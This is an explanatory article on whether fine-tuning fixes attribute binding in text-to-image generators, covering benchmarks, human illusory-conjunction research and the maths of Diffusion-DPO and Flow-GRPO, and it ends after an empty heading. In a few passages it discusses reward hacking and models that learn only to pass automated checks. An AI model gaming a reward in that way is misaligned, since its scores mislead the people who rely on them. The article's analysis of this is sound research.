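# Does fine-tuning fix attribute binding in generative models or only mask it?

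## Attribute binding and how text-to-image models work

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Attribute binding means giving each attribute in the prompt, such as a colour, shape or texture, to the object it describes. If the prompt is "a red cube and a blue ball", a picture of a blue cube and a red ball has the right objects and colours but pairs them incorrectly.

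Swapped colours are the clearest binding error. Another occurs when a colour spreads to a second object, such as when the prompt describes only the cube as red but the image shows a red cube and a red ball. Researchers often call this leakage, although *GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses the word only for a colour that appears on background objects.

A picture with a red cube and no ball has a different fault, an omission. If the ball is there but green, the model has made a feature error by adding an attribute that the prompt did not contain. Swaps and leaks are conjunction errors, which wrongly combine attributes and objects from the prompt, and only these count as binding errors. The terms come from research on human vision, where people who glimpse several coloured shapes sometimes report an "illusory conjunction", an object that combines features from different objects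 in the scene.

Generated pictures can be harder to sort than these categories suggest. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) describes missing objects, pairs of objects merged into one, colours swapped or ignored, and default colours where the prompt asked for something unusual. If the prompt asked for a purple carrot, an orange one would be a feature error, because the prompt never mentioned orange. A picture can also contain two errors, as when the ball is missing and the cube has the ball's blue colour.

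### From prompt to picture

Generation begins with the text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into vectors, which are lists of numbers. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a vector for each. Tokens influence one another's vectors, so the vector for "cube" can include some information about "red". The pairing of colors with objects can already be lost at this stage. If the encoder produces nearly the same vectors for "a red cube and a blue ball" as for "a blue cube and a red ball", later stages cannot recover which color belongs to which object.

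Three families of text encoder are in common use. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. Knowing what a photograph contains is usually enough to pick out its caption among many unrelated ones, so this training does little to teach CLIP which colour belongs to which object. CLIP also drops everything after the 77th token, as Kamath, Chang and colleagues note in *GenEval 2* (2025), but this matters only for long prompts. T5 is a text-only network trained to fill gaps in passages of text, a task for which grammar matters much more. The third family consists of large language models, including vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text. Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) uses a CLIP encoder, the IF models of the DeepFloyd group use T5, SD3.5-Medium combines two CLIP encoders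 with T5, and Alibaba's Qwen-Image uses a VLM.

The denoiser then makes the picture. It starts from random noise and turns it into an image step by step, guided by the text encoder's vectors. For recent models the mathematics is short. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, write the half-noisy image as

xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

where x₀ is a training image, x₁ is pure noise and t lies between 0 and 1. In training, the network receives xₜ, t and the text vectors and has to predict the direction v = x₁ − x₀. The loss is the squared error of that prediction. To generate a new image, the program starts from noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted directions back to t = 0, in 40 steps by default for SD3.5-Medium. No term of the loss stands for objects or colours, so the network learns to pair them only as far as the pairing helps it predict its training images.

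Older denoisers, including those of SD1.5 and its larger successor SDXL, are U-Nets, which shrink the image to a coarse grid and build it up again. Newer ones are mostly diffusion transformers, which cut the image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. PixArt-α, SD3.5-Medium, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image use diffusion transformers.

Text and image meet in cross-attention, the operation by which regions of the image read information from words of the prompt. Each image region i has a query vector qᵢ. Each token j has a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ, both computed from the text encoder's output. The region gives token j the weight

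wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

where d is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over all tokens. The region then receives the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ. For a correct picture, the region that is turning into the cube has to get "red" from somewhere, either from the token "red" itself or from a "cube" vector that already contains it, and it must take little from "blue". This is the second point at which the pairing can go missing. The text vectors may be faultless, and the ball still comes out red if its region puts too much weight on the wrong colour word. Many diffusion transformers, SD3.5-Medium among them, run a single attention operation over text tokens and image patches together, so that information also flows from image to text. The risk is the same.

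Binding can fail in a third way, during denoising. The early steps set the rough layout. If they form only one object when the prompt calls for two, the second object's colour may appear on the first object or in the background. Associations learned from the training images can also override the prompt, as in the carrot example.

Finally, the random seed is the number that fixes the starting noise. In standard sampling from a model like SD3.5-Medium, it is the only source of randomness, as Liu and colleagues point out, so the same prompt and seed always give the same picture. A different seed gives a different layout, and a model that swaps the colours with one seed may get them right with another. Binding is therefore a question of how often the model gets the attributes right across seeds, and a single picture of a blue cube shows very little about what the model can do.

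### How two benchmarks score binding

GenEval, the benchmark of Ghosh and colleagues, has 553 prompts in six tasks. One hundred of them test attribute binding, all using the template "a photo of a [colour A] [object A] and a [colour B] [object B]". The prompts randomly combine objects from 80 everyday classes with 11 basic colours, so one may pair a brown giraffe with a white stop sign. The model being tested generates four images per prompt. An object detector looks for the two objects, then the program crops each one, greys out its surroundings, and uses CLIP to select the best-fitting colour name. An image scores 1 if both objects are present in the right colours and 0 otherwise. Cropping and greying raised CLIP's agreement with human annotators on binding images from almost chance level (a Cohen's kappa of 0.01) to 0.49, compared with 0.65 between annotators.

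T2I-CompBench covers shape and texture as well as colour. The enlarged version, *T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan et al., 2025), has 1,000 prompts for each of the three, 700 for training and 300 for testing. Most follow a template with two adjectives and two nouns, but a fifth are freer, such as "a room with blue curtains and a yellow chair". Of the 300 test prompts, 200 use adjective-noun pairs that also occur in the training prompts and 100 use new ones. For scoring, the VLM BLIP answers a separate question about each object ("a green bench?", "a red car?"), and the program multiplies the two probabilities of "yes". An image with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 scores 0.54, whereas GenEval gives no partial credit.

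GenEval gives an image no credit whether the error is a swap, a missing ball or a green ball, so its "attribute binding" score measures how often all the objects and colours are correct. The choice of benchmark can also change which model scores higher. In the figures that Liu and colleagues collected, the image generator Janus-Pro-7B beats SD3.5-Medium on GenEval's binding prompts, 0.66 to 0.52, but loses to it on T2I-CompBench colour, 0.51 to 0.80.

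### Binding scores from 2022 to 2026

SD1.5, released in 2022, got 6% of GenEval's attribute-binding images right. SDXL got 23% a year later, and SD3.5-Medium got 52% in 2024. Ghosh and colleagues measured the four oldest models below, Liu and colleagues report SD3.5-Medium's score, and *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) reports the scores of PixArt-α and Qwen-Image.

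| Model | Text encoder | Denoiser | Two objects | One coloured object | Binding | Two objects × colour² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 | CLIP | U-Net | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| SD2.1 | CLIP (larger) | U-Net | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| SDXL | two CLIPs | U-Net | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| IF-XL | T5 | U-Net | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| PixArt-α | T5 | transformer | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
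| SD3.5-Medium | two CLIPs and T5 | transformer | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Qwen-Image | VLM | transformer | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The last column is a rough estimate of the binding score a model would get if drawing both objects, colouring the first and colouring the second were independent events, each with the model's success rate on GenEval's simpler tasks. SDXL draws two objects 74% of the time and colours a single object correctly 85% of the time, so its expected score is 0.74 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.53. It scored only 0.23, probably because it confuses the two objects' colours. SD3.5-Medium scored 0.52, which is about what missing objects and plain colour mistakes would produce by themselves. Independence is a crude assumption, so this does not prove that SD3.5-Medium never swaps colours, but it does mean that the model's binding score could rise substantially without any change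 in binding. Not all newer models show this pattern. In the same source, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 has a binding score of 0.61, compared with an expected 0.78.

No single component explains the rise in binding scores. Ghosh and colleagues suspected that a larger CLIP text encoder raised Stable Diffusion's score from 0.06 in version 1 to 0.15 in version 2. Training version 1 for longer had not helped, as five successive checkpoints scored between 0.05 and 0.10 in no clear order. But the three IF models scored 0.14, 0.17 and 0.35, even though they share one T5 encoder and differ in the size of their image networks. PixArt-α has both a T5 encoder and a transformer, yet it binds attributes about as badly as SD1.5.

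The wording of the prompt also affects the score. In *PE-OPSD* (2026), untuned SD3.5-Medium scored 0.47 on the binding task, and the same weights scored 0.64 after a language model rewrote the prompts in more detail. The 0.47 differs by five points from another laboratory's score for the same model.

GenEval no longer separates the best models. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) puts recent overall scores at about 0.90, and Kamath and colleagues' human annotators had already accepted 96.7% of the images that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana) made from rewritten GenEval prompts. Kamath and colleagues therefore built GenEval 2. Each of its 800 prompts contains three to ten elements, which can be objects, attributes, counts or relations. "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven. In their human evaluation, the best system, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts,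 got 85.3% of the elements right but only 35.8% of the prompts entirely right. Counting and spatial relations were harder than attributes, but when an attribute was wrong, it had often been applied to the wrong object.

*EvoGen-Harness* (October 2026) lists GenEval 2 attribute scores, assigned automatically by a VLM, of 0.67 for FLUX.1-dev, 0.84 for Qwen-Image and 0.90 for Nano Banana. Newer commercial models do better on a different test. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tagged the prompts that call for attribute binding and had a VLM work through a checklist for each image. GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 passed 97% of the checks, and the open model FLUX.2-dev passed 93%. The checklists cover everything in the tagged prompts, not only the pairing of attributes with objects, so the binding rate itself could be somewhat higher or lower.

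The remaining errors occur in crowded scenes and with unusual requests. Liang and colleagues show that GPT-Image-2 and Seedream 4.5, when asked for five mariachi musicians with a different instrument each, gave instruments to the wrong players or left some out. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) reports that Hunyuan 3.0 got the wall and window colours of one building wrong in a street of three. In *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (2026), Nano Banana Pro was asked for paisley-patterned pyramids and spread the paisley over the whole image. The best models of late 2026 should have little difficulty with a red cube and a blue ball. Hu and colleagues assembled 801 prompts at the limits of current models, on which Nano Banana Pro scores 23.9 out of 100. They sorted the prompts under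 nine headings, such as exact quantities and physical consistency, but none of the nine is attribute binding.

Outside researchers can retrain a model and examine its internals only if its weights are public, so SD1.5, SDXL and SD3.5-Medium still matter for this question. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned SD3.5-Medium with reinforcement learning, using GenEval's own checks as the reward, and its binding score rose from 0.52 to 0.86. The higher score could mean that the model learned to bind, that it now uses an existing ability more reliably, or that it learned only to produce images that pass the checks.

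## What human binding errors show, and what they do not

People make binding errors too, and psychologists have studied them since the 1970s. Their experiments offer ways to tell a real binding error from an unlucky guess. One patient they studied bound colours and shapes badly even when he had plenty of time to look.

### Feature-integration theory

Treisman and Gelade (1980) gave the best-known explanation in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*. They proposed that the visual system first registers simple features such as "red" or "vertical" across the whole scene at once, without effort. It handles colour, orientation, size and movement separately, so it has registered some red and a vertical line, but not whether the line is red. The viewer then attends to one location after another, combining the features at each into a single object. The features normally stay together afterwards,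 although they can separate in memory.

Any system that records features separately needs some step to bind them. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that represents colour and shape independently. If red, green, apple and pear are all active, nothing in the network indicates which fruit is red.

We do not see colourless shapes in the parts of a scene we are not attending to. Treisman and Gelade suggested that the brain still combines unattended features, guided partly by experience, which is why we are unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky. Where experience gives no guidance, the combinations may be random, and some will be illusory conjunctions.

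Their first test was a search task. Six people looked for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, on cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters. Neither color nor shape alone identified the target, so they had to check the combination. Search time rose linearly with the number of letters, at a rate that suggested people took about 60 milliseconds to check each one. It rose a little less than half as steeply when the target was present as when it was absent, roughly as expected if people check letters one by one and stop when they find the target. The same people also searched for "a blue letter or an S" among the same brown Ts and green Xs. When one was present, each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds.

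Treisman's *Visual Coding of Features and Objects* describes a second experiment, which tested whether people can know what they saw without knowing where it was. Participants glimpsed a grid of red Os and blue Xs and had to say whether it also contained an orange letter or an H, and where. When they misplaced the target by more than one square, they still identified it correctly about 70% of the time. When the target was instead a red X or a blue O among the red Os and blue Xs, participants who got the location wrong identified it no better than chance.

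The strict one-by-one version of the theory does not fit every kind of search. Treisman acknowledges that people find some combinations, such as colour with size, much faster than 60 milliseconds per item. They may be able to dismiss a whole group of distractors at once, for example everything moving sideways. Search times are also indirect evidence, because a slow search does not show that people ever see the wrong combination.

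### The illusory-conjunction experiments

Treisman and Schmidt (1982), in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*, looked for binding errors. They expected these errors when a brief exposure, a crowded display or a competing task kept people from attending to each object in turn. In one experiment, they showed participants two digits and several coloured letters for about 200 milliseconds. Participants reported the digits first, then any letters they had seen, with their colours. Treisman later reported that illusory conjunctions occurred on about a third of trials, nearly as often as correct combinations.

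That figure includes guesses and misread colours. Another of their experiments separated these from binding errors. *Principles of feature integration in visual perception* (Prinzmetal, 1981) describes that experiment in detail. Participants again reported black digits first, then said whether three coloured letters had included a particular one, such as a red N.

| Display | Example | What could produce a "yes" | "Yes" answers |
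|---|---|---|---|
| Target present | red N, green X, blue S | seeing the target, or a guess | 68% |
| Conjunction display | green N, red X, blue S | a guess, a misread colour, or the X's red joined to the N | 35% |
| Feature display | green N, brown X, blue S | a guess or a misread colour | 22% |

People can misread green as red in either target-absent display, but only the conjunction display has a red that could move to the N. The 13-percentage-point difference is therefore the evidence for binding errors. But it is much smaller than 35%, so most of the false alarms on conjunction displays would probably have happened without binding errors.

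The same difference could also arise if someone who noticed "some red" and "an N" answered yes without seeing a red N. Prinzmetal tested this by asking twelve people whether a plus sign had appeared in two short rows of circles, shown for 80 milliseconds on average. When the display held one vertical and one horizontal line in the same row, they reported a plus 22% of the time. When the lines were in different rows but equally far apart, the rate was 15%. With two parallel lines, which cannot make a plus, the rates were 7% in the same row and 5% in different rows. Noticing which features were present cannot explain why the rows mattered. Five of the twelve also remarked, unprompted, that they sometimes saw more pluses or lines than they had been told to expect.

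Treisman and Schmidt also varied the load in experiments described in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention* (Henderson and McClelland, 2020). In one, people saw four coloured shapes between two digits, and a marker shown afterwards told them which shape to report. They reported features of the other shapes more often than features that were not in the display. This difference disappeared in a follow-up without the digits, but the follow-up also marked the shape's position in advance, so the task was easier in two ways.

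### Correcting an error rate for guessing

Henderson and McClelland's own experiments show how the correction works. Each display had two digits, a target letter (X or F) and a distracting O, with the letters in two of four possible colours. Suppose the display has a pink X and a blue O, and someone recognises the X but misses its colour. A random guess will be pink a quarter of the time, blue a quarter of the time, and yellow or green the other half. Guessing should therefore produce half as many conjunction errors (blue) as colour errors (yellow or green), which gives

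estimated illusory conjunctions = conjunction errors − ½ × colour errors

With the digit task, 18 people made conjunction errors on 7.9% of trials and colour errors on 5.9%. Guesses probably account for 2.95 points of the conjunction errors, which is half the colour error rate. Subtracting them gives an estimate of about 5% for conjunction errors that were not guesses.

People got both the letter and its colour right on 78.9% of trials, but under the assumptions above, about three of those percentage points were lucky guesses. Some correct answers could also come from random pairing. If someone registers both colours but attaches them to the letters at random, half the reports will be right, so a 5% rate of observed illusory conjunctions could mean that binding failed on 10% of trials.

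The correction is rough. Henderson and McClelland told a second group to ignore the digits, and made the display briefer and fainter to keep accuracy about the same. Conjunction errors fell to 4.2% and colour errors rose to 10.6%, so the formula gives 4.2 − 5.3, or −1.1%, an impossible rate. People may have noticed the O's colour and ruled it out when guessing, which would have made their guesses unevenly spread.

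Ashby, Prinzmetal and colleagues (1996), in *A Formal Theory of Feature Binding in Object Perception*, went further and called the traditional way of detecting true illusory conjunctions "fundamentally flawed". They proposed a mathematical model in which identifying a feature and binding it are separate events, and binding errors come from uncertainty about where the features are. A viewer who knows only roughly where the blue was may assign it to the neighbouring letter. The model fitted data from two new experiments better than a model derived from feature-integration theory did. Henderson and McClelland considered it the more sophisticated method but kept the simple formula, because the model also requires the rates of other errors that were too rare in their data to estimate reliably.

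### Do the errors come from binding at all?

Donk (1999), in *Illusory conjunctions are an illusion*, argued that these errors do not show a failure of binding. When someone looks at a red T and a green O and reports a green T, they may have mistaken the O for a T and reported its colour correctly, which would be an error in recognising the letter. Donk changed the procedure to distinguish recognition errors from binding errors and found no sign of imperfect binding between colour and letter. Prinzmetal and colleagues (2001), in *Illusory conjunctions are alive and well*, agreed that people sometimes confuse letters this way but argued that such confusions cannot account for many of the published findings. The plus-sign experiment seems to be one of those findings, because if people were mistaking a single line for a plus, they should have done so about as often when shown two parallel lines.

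The role of attention is less certain. In *Illusory conjunctions*, Navon and Ehrlich found more conjunction errors than feature errors whether or not people also had to deal with digits. They argued that this follows from how researchers define the two errors, because a probe that combines two features from the display is closer to what people saw than a probe with only one. People may also forget which colour went with which letter, since they usually report the digits first. Henderson and McClelland tested this by telling participants only after the display which to report first. The corrected error rate was about 7.5% when participants reported the digits first and 4% when they reported the letter first, so forgetting might explain some of the errors but not all.

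Many reported illusory conjunctions also involve letters that were very close together, and people make these errors even when the display stays up for 15 seconds and they have nothing else to do. Henderson and McClelland attribute most of them to crowding, the difficulty of making out an object with others right beside it. They also found errors between well-separated letters, but these depended on where the target was relative to the digits and hardly at all on where the other letter was. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that features drift freely within the attended area. The evidence that healthy people make some real binding errors is fairly strong, but the exact rate depends on the correction, and the cause is still disputed.

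### A patient who erred with time to look

In 1995, Friedman-Hill, Robertson and Treisman reported the case of a patient, R.M. Two strokes had damaged the posterior parietal cortex on both sides of his brain, an area involved in judging where things are. According to UC Davis' *Patient Reveals Clues to How Brain 'Binds' Images Together*, R.M. would look at a red X and a yellow O and report a yellow X. He described colours that kept shifting or floated off to one side.

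R.M.'s errors did not depend on a brief display or a second task. *The Interaction of Spatial and Object Pathways* (1997) reports that he made many of them with only two letters in view, even when he looked straight at one and had up to ten seconds to answer. He also had severe trouble locating objects and reaching for them. This fits feature-integration theory, in which a shared location joins features, and it fits the model of Ashby and colleagues at least as well.

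Even R.M. may not have lost the pairings completely. *A world unglued*, a review of similar patients, describes a test in which he had to read a word in coloured print and ignore one in white. He did poorly, but in an indirect version of the test his reaction times reflected the correct pairing of colour and word. Some part of his brain apparently had the information, although he could not use it to pick out the coloured word.

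### Applying this to image generators

A healthy person who mistakenly reports a green T after a 200-millisecond glimpse can still bind colours to letters correctly with a longer look. Similarly, a model that generates a blue cube when prompted for a red one may still be able to bind. A correct picture is also weak evidence of binding. A model that assigned two colours to two objects at random would get half its pictures right, and a model prompted for a yellow banana and a red apple could succeed just by giving each fruit its usual colour.

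A more informative test is to make the task easier and see whether the errors go away. They mostly do in healthy people but persisted in R.M. For a generator, the equivalent would be using fewer objects, clearer wording or more attempts at the same prompt.

Treisman and Schmidt's feature display also has a direct equivalent for image generators. A researcher could compare pictures for "a red cube and a blue ball" with pictures for "a red cube and a green ball", and count the blue cubes in each set. Suppose 12% of the cubes are blue with the first prompt and 4% with the second. The blue in that 4% cannot have come from the ball, which is green, so only the other eight percentage points are evidence of binding errors. This comparison is safer than the guessing formula because generators do not choose colours evenly. Guessing evenly among GenEval's 11 colours would produce one swapped colour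 for every nine from outside the prompt.

### The same errors in vision-language models

VLMs are the closest artificial counterpart to the people in these experiments, because both answer questions about what they see. Campbell and colleagues (2024) linked VLMs' failures on tasks involving several objects, including counting and visual search, to the binding problem. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues then looked for the cause inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026).

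They first gave the model pictures of single coloured letters and compared the vectors it computed. Letters that shared a colour or a shape had fairly similar vectors. If the model had an unrelated code for every combination, a red L would be no closer to a red T than to a green T. The overall pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern that separate codes for colour and shape would produce, and at 0.63 with the pattern that one code per combination would produce. When the model had to find a green T in a crowded scene, its attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target, such as green Ls and red Ts.

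Haputhanthri and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of the model on 2,000 search scenes of 50 letters each. One learned to answer yes or no directly. The other learned to point first, writing out the coordinates, shape and colour of one letter after another before it answered. Both were nearly perfect when a scene contained a single target, even for colour and letter pairs that had not been targets in training. But when the researchers put up to 50 copies of the target into a scene, which should make it easier to find, only the pointing version still did well. The direct version had evidently learned some regularity of the training scenes, which its near-perfect score had hidden. Counting gave a similar result. After training on scenes of at most ten objects, the direct version's accuracy fell to 0% on larger numbers, while the pointing version still counted well.

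Pointing seems to work by making the model deal with objects one at a time. In Molmo-7B, a VLM that its developers had already trained to point, attention centred on each object as the model wrote that object's coordinates. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with another's, the model tended to give the other object's coordinates. The effect was strongest in layer 19. The remedy relied on worked examples generated for each task, and even the pointing version had trouble counting objects in real photographs.

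### Where the comparison breaks down

The people in these experiments perceived a scene, whereas an image generator produces a picture from a prompt that already states which colour goes with which object. In "a red cube and a blue ball" the pairing depends on grammar, but for the people it depended on location. A generator can therefore fail in the text encoder, before there is any picture. The comparison is somewhat closer during the early denoising steps, when the positions of the objects are still unsettled, a little like the uncertain locations in the model of Ashby and colleagues. However, none of the human experiments tested a process like this.

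A generator has no counterpart to a 200-millisecond exposure either, because the whole prompt stays available at every step. The closest equivalent to load is the number of objects and attributes in the prompt. "Attention" also means different things in the two fields. In feature-integration theory, a person attends to one place at a time, while cross-attention uses information from every word to update every region of the image at once.

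Expectations may also affect people and generators differently. Treisman reports that people who expected a carrot were no more likely to see a blue carrot as orange when another object was orange than when nothing orange was in view. In a generator, the colour an object usually had in the training images can override the colour in the prompt.

The VLM findings apply more directly to the VLMs that score generated pictures than to the generators. A VLM that confuses objects that share features could accept a picture with swapped attributes or reject a correct one. The risk is probably small for two objects on a plain background and larger for the crowded scenes in newer benchmarks.

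## How preference and reward fine-tuning act on a model

The detectors and VLMs that score generated pictures can also supply a training signal. Preference fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of pictures for the same prompt, with the better one labelled. Reward fine-tuning instead uses scores from an automatic judge, usually through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates pictures and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Both methods change how often the model produces each kind of picture, but neither contains a rule about which colour belongs to which object.

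### The ideal result of training with a KL penalty

Take one prompt. Let p₀(x) be the probability that the base model (the model before fine-tuning) generates picture x, p(x) the same probability for the tuned model, and r(x) the reward for that picture. The usual goal of training is to maximise

average reward under p − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

where KL(p ‖ p₀) = Σₓ p(x) log(p(x)/p₀(x)). This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the tuned model favours pictures that the base model rarely makes. Subtracting it is called a KL penalty, and β sets its strength.

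The best possible p has a simple form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made the basis of a training method. To find it, put both terms under one sum:

Σₓ p(x) [r(x) − β log(p(x)/p₀(x))] = −β Σₓ p(x) log[ p(x) / (p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)) ]

The numbers p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a proper set of probabilities, p\*(x), and the goal becomes

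β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p\*)

Training cannot change the first term. The divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when p equals p\*, so the best tuned model is

p\*(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

In the ideal tuned model, each picture's probability is proportional to its probability in the base model times a factor that depends only on its reward, so pictures with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies. If all correct pictures have the same reward and the base model puts the cube on the left in 70% of them, the ideal tuned model does too.

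Now suppose the reward is 1 for correct binding and 0 for anything else, and the base model binds correctly at rate q. The formula gives

new rate = q · exp(1/β) / (q · exp(1/β) + 1 − q)

With β = 0.5, the odds of a correct picture rise by a factor of exp(2), about 7.4. With β = 0.2, the factor is exp(5), about 148.

| Base rate | New rate, β = 0.5 | New rate, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
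| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A high score after tuning is therefore weak evidence of how often the base model succeeded, because tuning with a weak penalty can turn a one-in-a-hundred success into the usual outcome. But no value of β can raise a success rate of zero. Real generators probably give almost every picture some tiny probability, so the true rate is probably not exactly zero, but a rate of one in a trillion would be just as useless in practice.

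*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that a small β also reduces the variety of the outputs, can make training unstable and makes reward hacking more likely, in which the model raises the judge's score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

### Diffusion-DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues developed for language models, does without a separate judge. Rearranging the formula for p\* gives

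r(x) = β log(p\*(x)/p₀(x)) + β log Z

so any tuned model implies a reward: it is high for the pictures that the model has made more likely than they were before. DPO combines this with the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the chance that someone prefers picture w to picture l is σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Z is the same for both pictures and cancels. Training then adjusts the model until its implied rewards predict the labels.

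An image's probability is hard to compute in a diffusion model because countless denoising paths can produce the same image, and their probabilities would all have to be added up. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced, uses denoising errors instead. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* derives the method by replacing images with whole denoising paths, then replacing the loss with an upper bound that needs only one randomly chosen step. Each step is Gaussian, so its log-probability is a squared error plus a constant.

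A training step adds noise to the preferred picture w and the rejected picture l. The model in training and a frozen copy of the base model both predict that noise. In the notation of Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, slightly simplified, the loss is

d(w) = ½‖ε_θ(w) − ε‖² − ½‖ε₀(w) − ε‖²

d(l) = ½‖ε_θ(l) − ε‖² − ½‖ε₀(l) − ε‖²

loss = −log σ(−β [d(w) − d(l)])

Here ε is the noise, ε_θ is the tuned model's prediction and ε₀ is the base model's. The term d(w) is negative when the tuned model denoises the preferred picture better than the base model does, and d(l) is positive when it denoises the rejected picture worse. Either change lowers the loss. (This β also absorbs the number of denoising steps and a weight for the noise level, so its values are not comparable with the 0.5 and 0.2 above.)

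Before training, both terms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If β[d(w) − d(l)] falls to −2, the loss drops to 0.13 and the pair's weight in the gradient is 0.12, so the pair has little further influence. If the expression rises to +2, the model ranks the pair wrongly, the loss is 2.13 and the weight is 0.88. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

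Suppose the preferred picture shows a red cube and a blue ball, and the rejected one has the colours swapped. The loss can fall because the model gets better at the correct picture or only because it gets worse at the swapped one. When Fu and colleagues trained SD1.5 with the standard method, the error rose on both preferred and rejected pictures, but it rose more on the rejected ones. To address this, they scale down the rejected picture's part of the update whenever it would raise the error on the preferred one.

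### Flow-GRPO

Flow-GRPO, the method behind SD3.5-Medium's rise on GenEval, learns from the model's own pictures. For each training prompt, Liu and colleagues had the current model generate a group of 24 images and computed a reward R for each. An image's "advantage" is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With 0/1 rewards and 12 correct images out of 24, the advantages are +1 and −1. If only one image is correct, its advantage is about +4.8 and each failure gets only −0.2, so a rare success has a strong influence. If all 24 images get the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. When successes are rare, most groups would have this problem. At a base rate of 0.01,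 only about 21% of groups of 24 would contain a correct image, and at 0.001 only about 2%.

The method needs randomness in the sampling, and SD3.5-Medium normally has none after the starting noise. An ordinary step moves the half-noisy image xₜ along the predicted direction v, to xₜ + vΔt. Liu and colleagues replaced it with

xₜ + [v + (σₜ²/2t)(xₜ + (1 − t)v)]Δt + σₜ√|Δt| · ε

The last term adds fresh random noise ε. The extra term in the brackets compensates for it, so that in theory the images at each noise level follow the same distribution as before. The noise lets the model sample different paths and makes each step a Gaussian whose probability is easy to compute. The parameter a controls the amount of noise through σₜ = a√(t/(1 − t)). In tests on a text-rendering task, a = 0.1 slowed learning, 0.7 worked well, and far larger values degraded the images so much that they received no reward.

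The update compares the probability of each sampled step under the new model with its probability under the model that generated it. Call this ratio ρ. For each image and step, training maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A) − β · KL

The clipping removes the incentive to move ρ far from 1 in a single update. Because the steps are Gaussian, the KL penalty is a multiple of ‖v_θ − v₀‖², the squared distance between the directions that the tuned and base models predict. To save time, Liu and colleagues used 10 denoising steps during training and the usual 40 for testing. The training images were visibly worse, but training only required comparing them with one another.

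The rewards follow fixed rules and come from GenEval's own detector and colour classifier. For counting, the reward is 1 − |number drawn − number requested| / number requested, so drawing three giraffes instead of four earns 0.75. For colours and positions, an image earns part of the reward if the object count is right and the rest if the colour or position is right too. An image with the cube's and ball's colours swapped therefore earns the same partial reward as one with a red cube and a green ball. A group with no correct image can still train the model to draw both objects, but not to favour one wrong colouring over another.

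Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the ideal result. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives the effect for language models with 0/1 rewards. Apart from a small stabilising constant, each round of training multiplies the base model's odds of success by exp(1/(β√(q(1 − q)))), where q is the success rate in the previous round. With β = 0.5 and q = 0.01, that factor is about 500 million, compared with 7.4 without normalisation, so the ideal success rate after one round is almost 1 instead of 0.07. Normalisation makes the penalty far weaker for rare successes, but the base model's success rate must still be above zero.

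### Why real training departs from the formula

The formula treats each prompt separately, as if training could change the pictures for "a red cube and a blue ball" without affecting those for any other prompt. In a real network, all prompts share the same weights, so training on one can affect the others. Mroueh's analysis avoids this complication by assuming that the model can represent any set of probabilities.

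Because prompts share weights, training on easier prompts may improve results on a prompt where the base model practically never succeeds. Liu and colleagues found gains on objects missing from the training prompts, which do not follow from the formula alone. Changes to shared weights can also harm other abilities. In one preference-tuning experiment on SDXL, described below, the GenEval counting score fell from 0.42 to 0.15 while colour binding improved.

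Optimisation is also inexact. Training runs for a limited time on a limited sample of pictures, and Diffusion-DPO minimises an upper bound on the intended loss, not the loss itself. In Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues set β to 0.04 for the GenEval task. Even without normalisation, the formula would then raise a one-in-a-billion success rate to about 0.99, so almost every training prompt should end up near a perfect score. The tuned model scored 0.86 on GenEval's binding prompts. Some shortfall is unsurprising because these prompts were new, though built from the same template as the training prompts, but finite training probably limited the result far more than the KL penalty did.

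### What Flow-GRPO gained

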